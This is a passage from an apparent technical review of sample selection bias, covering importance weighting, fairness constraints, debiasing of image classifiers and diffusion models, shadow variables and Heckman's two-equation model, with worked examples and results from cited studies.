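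In another simulation, the selected data included 80% of negatives from each group, but 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other. Someone with a true 0.50 chance of being positive then gets a score of about 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. A single cut-off would treat people with the same risk differently, although the model would look well calibrated on the selected data.

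A third standard, separation, requires that people with the same label have the same distribution of scores in every group. Pfohl and colleagues find that it carries over only if the features are related to the group only through the label, the model does not use the group, and selection does not depend on the group. The last requirement seems stricter than necessary. In the running example, a model that uses only the score treats positives in a0 and a1 alike in the population, however its training data were selected.

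### Gender and dates in language models

Language models learn from text that is far from a random sample of what people have written or done. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), an early study of the consequences, applied the theorem to the link between gender and dates.

A person's gender at birth does not depend on the year. But McMilin assumes that having a Wikipedia biography depends on access to resources, which in turn depends on gender, time and place. Access to resources is thus a collider, and selecting people by its effect, a biography, links gender to dates.

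McMilin tested this on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. The test sentences had a blank in place of the pronoun and said only that someone was, for example, a teenager in 1953. There were 60 sentences for each year, and the years ran from 1801 to 2001. The probabilities of male and female pronouns changed with the year, with no obvious trend by model size.

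In McMilin's graph, gender affects both the missing pronoun and access to resources, which in turn affects entry into the dataset. If the rest of the sentence does not reveal the person's gender, the path from the pronoun to S is open. By the theorem, the true probability of each pronoun given the sentence then cannot be recovered from the text alone.

When the sentence determines the gender, selection cannot distort the prediction. McMilin tested this with sentences about a doctor and a patient, adding a range of dates. When the blank referred to a patient the sentence identified as a man or a woman, the larger RoBERTa model's probability of a female pronoun differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between the earliest and latest dates. In sentences that left the gender open, it differed by 9 to 20 points.

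These results fit the hypothesis but don't prove that selection is the cause. Older texts may use "he" more often for people of unknown gender, which would also produce a link between dates and pronouns.

Later models are much larger, but their training text is still selected. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that developers' own filters can add to the problem, since a filter for toxic text may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. Such a filter uses the whole document, including the words the model should learn to predict, so selection depends on the label. Unlike most users of selected data, developers can keep what they filter out and compare it with the rest. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a benchmark for checking the outcome, which compares the statistics in models' answers with those from large population surveys.

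### Causal effects and experiments

Similar theorems exist for the effects of interventions, where selection can combine with confounding. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, by Bareinboim and Tian, gives an algorithm for recovering an effect in the whole population from selected data. Correa and colleagues proved that when this algorithm fails, no other method can succeed with the same graph and data, and they added a stronger method for cases where some unbiased data are available. Other researchers study effects only among the selected people. *s-ID* (2023) gives a complete algorithm for finding these effects when every variable is recorded, and *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (2024) gives a sufficient condition when some are not. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, by Chen and Mooij (2026),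 covers the case where researchers learn the graph from data and know it only in part.

Randomized experiments need correction too. In *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, He, Wang and Li (2025) simulated a drug trial that enrolled 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. In the full population, 60% of patients would recover on the standard drug, but only 53% did so in the trial. They averaged the trial's recovery rates for severe and mild cases, giving each equal weight because each made up half the population, and got 61%. For the new drug, the true rate was 81%, the trial's rate was 77% and the corrected rate was 82%. The correction works because only severity affected enrolment and the researchers knew how common severe cases were in the population.

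## How is a classifier corrected when the selection probabilities can be estimated?

In the simulated drug trial, the researchers corrected the recovery rate by counting severe and mild cases in proportion to their shares of the whole population. The same idea works for training a classifier. Each record gets an importance weight, which sets how much it counts in training, and records of people who rarely enter the dataset get large weights.

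### Deriving the weight

Bayes' theorem links the observed distribution to the true one:

P(x, a, y | S=1) = P(S=1 | x, a, y) × P(x, a, y) / P(S=1)

Solving for the true distribution gives

P(x, a, y) = w(x, a, y) × P(x, a, y | S=1), where w(x, a, y) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, a, y)

The weight w is the share of the whole population that enters the dataset, divided by the chance that this kind of person enters.

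To see why this corrects training, take any classifier and let its loss on a record be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its error in the population is its average loss, which we can rewrite using the formula above:

Σ loss × P(x, a, y) = Σ loss × w(x, a, y) × P(x, a, y | S=1)

The right-hand side is the average of loss times weight in the observed distribution, which we can estimate from the dataset. So the weighted error on the sample equals the true error, apart from chance variation. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) proved this for selection that depends only on the features. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) gave the general version, which relies on the overlap condition.

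In the running example, 1,600 of the 2,000 people enter the dataset, so P(S=1) is 0.8. Positives in a0 enter with probability 0.2, so their weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Everyone else enters with probability 1 and gets a weight of 0.8.

| Records in a0 | Number in dataset | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, positive | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| High score, negative | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Low score, positive | 20 | 4 | 80 |
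| Low score, negative | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |

Weighting raises the share of positives among high scorers from 0.44 to 320/400 = 0.80, the true value. A classifier trained on the weighted records accepts high scorers in a0, so accuracy there recovers from 50% to 80%.

The weights also correct the accuracies measured in testing. Rejecting all of a0 looked more accurate than the correct rule before weighting (83% against 80%). In the weighted records, rejecting all of a0 is right for 400 of 800 (50%) and the correct rule for 640 (80%), the same accuracies as in the population.

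Many learning algorithms accept weights directly, and the constant P(S=1) can be left out because it affects all records equally. For other algorithms, Zadrozny recommends resampling by keeping each record with a probability proportional to its weight. In the running example, this would keep all 100 positives from a0 and a fifth of the other records. The result resembles a random sample of the population but has only 400 records.

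### Dividing the odds

When selection depends only on group and label, there is a shortcut that needs no retraining. Selection multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by r, as shown earlier, so dividing by r restores them. In a0, the observed odds for high scorers are 0.8, and 0.8/0.2 = 4 is the true value. If q is the probability that a model trained on the selected data gives a person, the corrected probability is

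q / (q + r × (1 − q))

With q = 0.44 and r = 0.2, this gives 0.80. The weights have the same effect, because a positive in a0 counts five times as much as a negative (4 against 0.8), which multiplies the odds by 1/r.

We can also leave the probabilities uncorrected and change the threshold instead. The true odds are at least 1 when the observed odds are at least r, so the classifier should accept people whose observed probability is at least r/(1+r). For a0 the threshold is 0.17 instead of 0.5, so the classifier accepts high scorers, at 0.44, and rejects low scorers, at 0.05.

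A rough estimate of r can be enough to make the right decisions. In a0, the observed odds are 0.8 for high scorers and 0.05 for low scorers, so any value of r between 0.05 and 0.8 works. A model that reports probabilities needs a better estimate. If we took r to be 0.4, high scorers would get a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.80.

### When training needs no weights

If selection depends only on the features, the share of positives at each value of the features is already correct, and some learning methods recover it without weights. Zadrozny tested four methods on Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict income, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people. The results were as follows:

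- **Logistic regression**, which models the probability of the label directly, approached the accuracy it reached with unbiased data as the training set grew.
- **Naive Bayes**, which treats the features as independent given the label, got worse as the biased training set grew.
- **A support vector machine**, which looks for a boundary between the two labels, improved with more data but stayed behind its unbiased counterpart.
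- **A decision tree** did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had suggested that selection would affect it.

However, testing needs weights whichever method produced the classifier, because average accuracy depends on how common each kind of person is. Zadrozny illustrates this with records of donors to a charity, whose average donation was 15.62. Richer people gave more, and the simulated selection kept 90% of people with higher incomes and 30% of the rest. Over 1,000 simulated samples, the unweighted averages were consistently too high, while the weighted averages centred on 15.62 with slightly more spread.

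### Where the probabilities come from

Sometimes the data collector chooses the selection probabilities, as when a survey office samples one in ten city households and one in two rural ones. Otherwise, we have to estimate them using data from outside the dataset.

Selection probabilities can often be estimated from a list of the population without labels. A hospital, for example, may have the characteristics of all its patients but know how a treatment turned out only for those who received it. Zadrozny proposes training a second classifier on the full list to predict who was selected. Cortes and colleagues group similar people and use the fraction of each group that is in the dataset. If 180 of the 500 people in a group are in the dataset, the estimated selection probability is 0.36.

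This works only if the label doesn't affect selection once the features are known. In the running example, the selection rate in a0 is 0.36 for high scorers (180 of 500) and 0.84 for low scorers (420 of 500). Weights based on these rates are the same for positives and negatives with the same score, so the share of positives among high scorers stays at 0.44. In the weighted test, rejecting everyone still has a higher accuracy (75%) than the correct rule (70%). Estimating unknown selection rates that depend on the label requires further assumptions.

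A small, labeled random sample of the population, called a reference sample, avoids this problem. Suppose we draw 200 people at random and find out their labels. About 40 of them (20%) are high-scoring positives from a0, compared with 80 of the 1,600 people in the dataset (5%). Dividing 20% by 5% gives the correct weight, 4.

With many features, nearly every record is unique and counting fails. Researchers then train a classifier to tell the reference sample from the dataset. If it gives a record probability p of coming from the reference sample, the weight is

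w = p / (1 − p) × (size of the dataset / size of the reference sample)

For high-scoring positives in a0, p is 40/120, or one third, so the weight is 0.5 × 8 = 4 again.

This technique is still in use. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) describes using it to combine a small high-quality sample with a large biased one, with cross-validation so that no record gets its weight from a classifier trained on that record. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses it to test sound classifiers when only some of the recordings are labelled. The weighting classifier compares the labelled recordings with the full pool, using the audio model's numerical summaries.

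We can also combine several biased datasets to correct their bias if we know how each was selected and they overlap. Suppose one clinic registers a random share of people under 60, and another registers a random share of people over 40. The first has 300 patients under 40 and 200 aged 40 to 60. The second has 100 aged 40 to 60 and 150 over 60. We can then estimate that the population has three younger and three older people for every two aged 40 to 60. Without the overlap, we could not tell how large the population one clinic draws from is relative to the other's.

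Another method, kernel mean matching, finds the weights without estimating the selection probabilities. It chooses weights that make the dataset's weighted average features match the average features of the unlabelled list. The features are rich enough that two distributions have the same averages only if they are identical.

Cortes and colleagues compared kernel mean matching with counting on nine tasks that involved predicting a number. Weights from counting reduced the error in all nine, while those from kernel mean matching reduced it in five and increased it in four. For each task, the researchers tried ten random ways of biasing the data and reported the one where perfect weights helped most, so the tests favoured correction in general.

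### What large weights cost

Large weights make results less stable because a few records dominate the estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. The 1,600 records in the running example have an effective sample size of 1,000.

If only 1% of the positives in a0 enter instead of 20%, the dataset has five of them, each counting 100 times as much as any other record. The dataset has 1,505 records, but its effective sample size is about 78. One more or one fewer positive from a0 would change the estimated number of positives there by 100.

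Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that the variance of the weights equals their average square minus 1, and that this average square controls how fast weighted training converges. In one experiment, the population and the sample each formed two clusters, with only one cluster centre in common. Weighted training succeeded when the sample's clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the population's. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, even though the weights were exactly right. A narrow sample contains very few points from the outer regions of the population, and those few get very large weights.

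In a simulation from *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), the effective sample size of the matched weights also fell, from 218 to 26, as the overlap between the sample and the target population shrank. Weighted estimates were still much better than unweighted ones, which got worse quickly.

A common remedy is to cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. In the example with five positives, a cap of 20 lowers each positive's weight from 100 to 20 and raises the effective sample size from 78 to about 730. But the four high-scoring positives then count as 80 people against 100 high-scoring negatives, so the classifier again rejects everyone in a0.

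*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a smoother method, the relative density ratio, which divides the true density by the density of a mixture of the true and observed distributions. If the true distribution makes up a tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. A weight of 4 becomes 3.1 and a weight of 100 becomes 9.2. Because the weights change, this method also leaves some bias.

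Errors in the estimated probabilities matter most where selection is rare. If the true probability is 0.50 and we estimate 0.51, the weight hardly changes, but if it is 0.01 and we estimate 0.02, the weight is half what it should be. For a family of methods that includes support vector machines, Cortes and colleagues bounded the harm that can result when we estimate the weights by counting. The bound grows with B², where B is the largest inverse selection probability, and shrinks with the square root of the number of population records of the rarest kind. B is 5 in the running example and 100 in the version with five positives, so the bound is 400 times as large in the second case. The actual harm can be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

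Modest weights do not guarantee a good correction either. Tests of whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answers often use only the problems that the model solved. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this as selection and estimates each problem's chance of being solved from its number of reasoning steps. The largest weight was only 3.83, but weighting removed just 23% of the gap in faithfulness between solved problems and all problems, giving an estimate of 56.4% when the true rate was 50.7%. A more flexible estimate of the probabilities removed 34% of the gap. The corrections probably fell short because solved and unsolved problems differ in faithfulness even when they have the same number of steps.

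Because of these weaknesses, some researchers use other methods when selection is strong. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, write that weighting has large estimation errors under strong selection, so they train a classifier for the worst case instead. Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, write that weighting can work less well with small samples or many features. Their self-training method uses a model trained on the biased data to guess labels for unlabelled population records, adds some of the confident guesses to the training data, and repeats. It chooses these records separately for each label and makes sure they differ from each other, so that the model does not just reinforce its existing predictions. With neural networks, this method was more accurate on all 11 datasets tested than training on the biased data alone.

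### Fair classifiers

Developers who want a classifier to treat groups equally often add a fairness constraint during training. On selected data, the constraint applies to the distribution of the selected sample instead of the true distribution. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, therefore apply the importance weights to both the training error and the constraint. Their constraint limits the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. They assume that selection depends on the features and the group but not on the label.

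The training algorithm allows for errors in the estimated selection probabilities by alternating between two steps. It first finds the probabilities, within a set distance of the estimates, that make the classifier's error largest, and then adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. One version of the algorithm estimates the probabilities from unlabelled population records. Another, for use without such records, divides the training data into 300 clusters and varies each cluster's weight within limits to find the largest error.

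Du and Wu tested this on Adult and on Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high or low income. For Adult, they kept 70% of people with at least ten years of education and 30% of the others. For the Dutch data, they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people. The table shows results on test data without this selection. Du and Wu call a classifier fair if the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

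| Logistic regression trained on | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap (points) | Dutch, accuracy | Dutch, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sample | 81.3% | 13.7 | 76.7% | 14.0 |
| Selected sample | 78.8% | 12.3 | 68.2% | 10.1 |
| Selected sample, fairness constraint | 76.2% | 9.6 | 66.2% | 9.9 |
| Same, with weights in the error only | 78.8% | 10.5 | 68.8% | 8.1 |
| Same, with weights in the error and the constraint | 78.2% | 4.2 | 69.1% | 4.1 |
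| Same, without population records | 76.8% | 2.4 | 67.6% | 3.7 |

On Adult, the ordinary fairness constraint seemed to work during training, with a gap of 2.3 points, but the gap on the test data was 9.6 points. Only the versions with weights in the constraint met the standard on the test data.

Weighting recovered only part of the accuracy lost to selection. For comparison, Du and Wu included a robust weighting method without a fairness constraint. It reached 80.5% accuracy on Adult, recovering about two thirds of the loss, and 70.4% on the Dutch data, recovering about a quarter. Logistic regression should lose little accuracy from selection on a recorded feature if its formula fits the data, so the large loss on the Dutch data suggests that the formula was too simple for them.

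### Misleading correlations in images

Image datasets often link a class to an irrelevant attribute. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nearly every example of a given digit has the same background colour, so a classifier can learn the colour instead of the shape. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) weights each image by 1 / P(class | attribute).

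This is a special case of the importance weight. If class and attribute are independent in the target distribution, and the attribute is as common there as in the dataset, the target distribution divided by the observed one is P(class) / P(class | attribute). The numerator is constant when all classes are equally common. The target distribution is an assumption about how the world should look and has not been checked against a reference sample.

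Usually nobody has recorded the attribute, so Do and colleagues train a deliberately biased classifier, briefly and with a loss function that favours easy patterns, in the hope that it learns only the attribute. An image is treated as typical and gets a small weight if this classifier gives its correct label a high probability, and is treated as an exception and gets a large weight, up to a cap, if the probability is low. On a version of Colored MNIST with one exception for every 200 typical images, a cap of 200 worked best.

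The table shows accuracy when 0.5% of the training images are exceptions. The other datasets are Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Biased CelebA. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each type of object usually appears with the same kind of image distortion. In Biased CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond people are nearly always women. The last two columns come from the conference version, where Do and colleagues also tested methods that use the recorded attribute.

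| Dataset | No correction | Weights, attribute not recorded | Weights, attribute recorded | BiasBal, attribute recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 80.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 28.0% | 45.8% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Biased CelebA | 77.4% | 87.5% | 86.5% | 87.7% |

BiasBal is closely related to the odds rule. It corrects for the link between class and attribute by assuming that images with the same class and attribute follow the same distribution in the dataset as in the target. It beat weighting by the recorded attribute in all nine comparisons, across three datasets and three shares of exceptions. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, weights estimated with the biased classifier also did better than weights based on the recorded attribute. The estimated weights therefore seem to help for reasons the theory doesn't cover, perhaps because they also emphasise images that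 are hard to classify.

Newer methods use image generators. A biased classifier can memorise the few training images that break the dataset's typical combinations, and its confidence can then no longer be used to identify them. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) avoids this by training the biased classifier on synthetic images that mostly repeat those combinations. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) instead generates extra images of under-represented groups and adds them to the training data. In its experiments, this outperformed methods that change the training objective, as weighting does, and other methods that add synthetic images. This requires a generator that can produce realistic images of those groups.

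### Image generators trained on biased data

Image generators have the same problem, since they reproduce the proportions in their training data. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. They had a large biased dataset and a small reference sample, and knew only which of the two each image came from.

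The probabilities from a classifier trained to tell the biased set from the reference set can serve as weights, but the classifier becomes overconfident when the images are complex and the reference sample is small. In one experiment on face photographs, more than 75% of the biased images got a weight below 0.01, so the model trained with these weights learned almost nothing from those images.

Kim and colleagues addressed this problem by using the noise that diffusion training already adds to images. Noise makes the two sets more alike, so the classifier estimates the ratio of their densities more accurately. Each training image is weighted using this ratio, so its weight changes with the noise level. In a simple two-dimensional test, the total error of these weights was 39% of that of fixed weights. They also use the ratio to correct the direction in which the model learns to move a noisy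 image, so that the image moves away from the biased distribution and towards the true one.

The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with some classes made rare. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the generated images differ from the full unbiased dataset; lower is better. The reference sample was 5% or 50% of the size of the biased dataset.

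| Training method | 5% reference | 50% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sample only | 16.47 | 5.19 |
| All data, no weights | 12.99 | 7.35 |
| Fixed weights | 15.79 | 4.28 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 11.51 | 4.06 |

With the small reference sample, fixed weights did worse than no weights. Most of the new method's gain came from the correction. With a 5% reference sample, the correction alone scored 11.62 (lower is better), while the noise-dependent weights alone scored 13.27, slightly worse than no weights.

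The method reduced the bias but did not remove it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 46.5% of the images show women without black hair, and the target was 25%. The unweighted model generated this group 42.8% of the time, the model with fixed weights 34.6%, and the new method 31.0%. A model trained only on the reference sample came closer, at 28.0%, but its images matched the unbiased data less well overall.

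More recent methods mostly do without a reference sample. For molecules, physics provides a formula for each structure's energy, which determines how common that structure should be. *Potential Score Matching* (2025) uses this formula to correct a diffusion model trained on the first 1,000 frames of a simulation. An ordinary diffusion model reproduced the bias of those frames, while the corrected one came closer to the true distribution. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts a trained image generator as it produces images, without reference data or retraining. This can make the output more balanced, but it cannot match the proportions of a particular population without outside information.

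## How can selection that depends on the outcome or on unrecorded variables be identified?

When the label affects who enters the dataset, weights estimated from an unlabelled list of the population do not correct the bias, and a labelled random sample is often too expensive. Statisticians call such labels missing not at random, because whether a label is missing depends on its value, even among people with the same recorded characteristics. Unrecorded causes of both the label and entry create the same problem. Several methods can still recover the true distribution, but each relies on an extra assumption about selection or the population.

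### Shadow variables

In the running example, selection ignores the score once we know a person's group and label, so the dataset shows the right share of high scorers among the positives in a0 (80%) and among the negatives (20%). Suppose we also have an unlabelled list of the whole group, on which 500 of the 1,000 members have a high score. If p is the group's share of positives, then

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

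and p is 0.5. So the group has 500 positives. The dataset contains 100 of them, which makes their selection probability 0.2, and the rest of the true distribution follows. The list also rules out the rival population from earlier, with 100 positives and 500 negatives, because only 30% of that population would have a high score.

A variable that plays the part of the score is called a shadow variable. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, give two conditions for it:

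- It is unrelated to selection among people with the same label and the same other features.
- It is related to the label among people with the same other features.

The second condition matters because a score that was high for half of the positives and half of the negatives would give 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, which is true for every p.

If the label and the shadow variable each have two values, the two conditions are enough. There are five unknowns: three for the joint distribution of the label and the shadow variable, and one selection probability each for positives and negatives. The data also provide five numbers: three from the selected records, the overall selection rate, and the share of unselected people who have a high score.

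For the general case, let Z be the shadow variable. The data show only the product P(y | z) × P(S=1 | y), so two candidate models fit equally well when they agree on this product for every y and z. Miao and colleagues prove that we can identify the true distribution exactly when no two candidates satisfy

P₁(y | z) / P₂(y | z) = P₂(S=1 | y) / P₁(S=1 | y)

The right-hand side does not change with z, the shadow variable, so a rival model must differ from the truth by the same factor at every value of z. Few models can do this if z is informative.

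A shadow variable with too few values is not informative enough to identify the outcome's distribution. Suppose a test is positive for 20% of healthy people, 50% of mildly ill people and 80% of severely ill people. If half the population tests positive, everyone might be mildly ill, or half might be healthy and half severely ill. For the same reason, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), a yes-or-no record of whether someone completed a task cannot identify the distribution of a five-point rating.

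According to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015), identification with a continuous outcome, such as a price, requires at least one continuous shadow variable and some further conditions. For example, Miao and colleagues show that it is enough for the outcome to be some function of the shadow variable plus normally distributed noise. Selection may then depend on the outcome in any way.

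Miao and colleagues describe two real candidates. In a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps because of what they would have reported. Every child had a parent's report, which should agree closely with the teacher's view but is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. In a Chinese survey, some homeowners did not know the current value of their home but remembered its original price. The original price should predict the current value and should not otherwise affect whether the owner knows that value.

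Researchers can sometimes construct a shadow variable. *Two-Stage Shadow Inclusion Estimation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers a voluntary training programme for would-be pilots. Officials use the paperwork to choose whom to test, and release only scores above a cut-off. Passion for flying is unrecorded, but it affects both who trains and how well they score. Li and colleagues predict who trains from the recorded variables, one of which must affect training but not the score directly. The part of the decision to train that this prediction does not explain partly reflects passion, so it is related to the score. It can serve as a shadow variable if the officials learned about candidates' passion only through the recorded variables and the score.

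### Why good shadow variables are rare

A shadow variable can meet both conditions and still be of little use if it is only weakly related to the outcome. Suppose 52% of positives and 48% of negatives had a high score. The equation would still give p = 0.5 if exactly half of the group had a high score. But if the share in the list were 51% by chance, the equation would give p = 0.75. With the original shares of 80% and 20%, the same error would change p only to 0.52.

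*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) uses simulations to measure how a weak shadow variable limits estimates of the outcome's effect on selection. The simulations varied the correlation between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome that other features do not explain. With a correlation of 0.5 and 8,000 records, 89% of the valid confidence sets for the effect had finite limits at both ends. With a correlation of 0.05, only 7% did.

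Bücker also re-examined an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had the weakest link to acceptance. It also had almost no link to default, with a test statistic of 0.33 where the usual standard is 10. The study estimated that being a good risk multiplied the odds of acceptance by 939, but Bücker's rough 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

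None of the other 12 characteristics was a good substitute. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, and it was also one of the characteristics most closely tied to acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club from 2014. The credit score was again the best predictor of default, but it affected selection because the lender required a minimum score for funding.

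Bücker proves that if a lender accepts applicants according to the best prediction of default that its type of model allows, no characteristic that improves the prediction can be a shadow variable. Any such characteristic changes an applicant's chance of acceptance. A shadow variable would have to contain information about default that the lender's model misses. For instance, if the risk of default depends on the square of some quantity and the model allows only linear effects, the square could be a shadow variable.

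In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic became usable only when the lender's model could not represent any of its effect on default. Another possibility is to study a different outcome from the one the lender predicts. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) also calls finding a suitable shadow variable challenging.

### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published a different solution in 1979. It uses one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

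Y = βX + e

S = 1 if γW + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

Here Y is a number, such as an exam mark. X contains the features that affect it, W contains the variables that affect selection, and β and γ are coefficients. The noise terms e and u stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman's model assumes that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that the standard deviation is σ for e and 1 for u. If ρ is positive, people who are more likely to enter for unrecorded reasons also tend to have higher outcomes.

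We can now work out the average outcome among selected people in four steps:

1. Selected people are those with u > −γW. The chance of this is Φ(γW), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Because the noise terms are jointly normal, e equals ρσu plus a part unrelated to u. The average of e among selected people is therefore ρσ times their average u.
3. To find their average u, we integrate u × φ(u) from −γW upwards, where φ is the normal density, and divide by Φ(γW).
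4. The slope of φ(u) is −u × φ(u), so the integral is φ(γW).

The result is

average of Y among selected people = βX + ρσ × φ(γW) / Φ(γW)

The fraction φ/Φ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is about 0.2 for people with a 90% chance of entering, 0.8 for those with a 50% chance and 1.75 for those with a 10% chance. People who enter despite a low chance tend to have unrecorded traits that strongly favour entry, so they need the largest correction.

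Heckman's method first estimates γ from everyone, selected or not, and computes the ratio for each selected person. It then regresses Y on X and the ratio. The ratio's coefficient estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β is free of selection bias if the assumptions hold.

Suppose we know the marks only of people who finish a course. Among people with identical features, 90% of those who live nearby finish, with an average mark of 62, and 50% of those who live far away finish, with an average of 68. The inverse Mills ratios for the two groups are about 0.2 and 0.8. If distance does not affect ability, the 6-point gap in marks must come from the 0.6 gap between these ratios, so ρσ is 10. Both 62 − 10 × 0.2 and 68 − 10 × 0.8 equal 60, the average mark if everyone had finished.

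Distance makes this calculation possible because it affects selection but not the mark. Without such a variable, the inverse Mills ratio would depend only on X, and the regression could separate its effect from that of X only because the ratio is curved in X and βX is linear. The ratio is only slightly curved, falling from 1.5 to 0.8 to 0.3 as γW goes from −1 to 0 to 1, so the estimate would depend heavily on the assumption that the noise is exactly normal.

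A variable like distance is the reverse of a shadow variable, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) points out. Distance affects who finishes but has no direct effect on the mark, whereas a shadow variable is related to the outcome but has no direct effect on selection.

Li and colleagues write that Heckman's method cannot handle selection caused by the outcome. This claim seems too strong for the linear model. If we add a term δY to the selection equation and replace Y with βX + e, we get another equation of the same form, with new coefficients and the noise term δe + u, so the correction still works if the other assumptions hold.

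### A classifier built on the same idea

Heckman's correction term assumes that the outcome follows a linear equation, which does not suit yes-or-no labels. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, start from a version by the economist William Greene. Greene's method adds a noise term ε to logistic regression and lets the selection equation depend on the same ε. Once we fix ε, the label and selection are independent, so the likelihood of a labelled record is

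average over ε of P(Y=y | x, ε) × P(S=1 | w, ε)

A record without a label contributes only the probability that S=0 to the likelihood. A computer estimates the averages over ε with random draws and searches for the parameters that maximize the likelihood of the data.

Mai and colleagues object that unlabelled records do not contribute to the gradient for β, the classifier's coefficients. This alone is not a fault, because a record without a label contains no direct evidence about how features relate to labels. Unlabelled records still influence β indirectly, through the estimates of γ and ρ.

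Their own method, BiasCorr, makes the unlabelled records count directly. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on all records to predict whether a record has a label.
2. Train a second model on the labelled records to predict the label, and use its predictions to fill in the missing labels.
3. Average the first model's probabilities over the unlabelled records, and replace S=0 with this average, s̄, for each of them.
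4. Train the final classifier on all the records with Greene's formula.

Mai and colleagues prove that BiasCorr's training loss has less bias than Greene's if the share of unlabelled records is above 1/(2 − s̄). With s̄ = 0.3, the threshold is about 59%. The proof assumes that the selection model is accurate and that both methods predict labels equally well. Some bias remains even when both models are exactly right, so the theorem does not show that either method recovers the true distribution.

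They tested BiasCorr on three datasets. For Adult, the task was to predict whether someone works for the government or a private employer, and they hid the labels of everyone with 12 or fewer years of education. For a German credit dataset, they hid the labels of people who had been employed for a year or less. For a survey on drug use, they hid the labels of people who scored high on openness. The table shows accuracy on test data.

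| Training method | Adult | German credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no labels hidden | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| Logistic regression, labelled records only | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| BiasCorr, logistic regression fills in labels | 70.1% | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| BiasCorr, neural network fills in labels | 85.7% | 71.3% | 67.4% |

On Adult, BiasCorr with a neural network recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. But the comparison lacks a neural network trained on the labelled records alone, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the correction rather than the more flexible model. On the other two datasets, the best gains over Greene's method were about 6 people out of 300 and 14 out of 566.

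The experiments also did not test selection on the label. The researchers hid labels according to a recorded feature, such as education, so selection did not depend on the label given that feature. BiasCorr fills in missing labels using a model trained only on the labelled records. If positives were less likely to have labels, as in the running example, that model would share the bias and label nearly everyone in a0 negative.

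### Finding the edge of a selected sample

Shadow variables and Heckman's model need data on people outside the dataset. *Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) uses only the selected records, but makes an assumption about the shape of the population distribution. It also assumes linear selection, in which a record enters the dataset if a weighted sum of its variables is above a threshold.

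To see how this can work, imagine a bell curve with its right-hand end cut off. The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic function, and two different quadratics cannot agree along a whole stretch of values. The remaining part of the curve therefore determines the missing part. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken prove three results of this kind:

- If the population belongs to a known exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution, the data identify both the population and the boundary, provided that the boundary is sharp.
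- If the population is normal, this remains true when normally distributed noise blurs the boundary.
- If we know only that the population has a certain kind of symmetry, the data identify a sharp boundary that removes less than half of the population.

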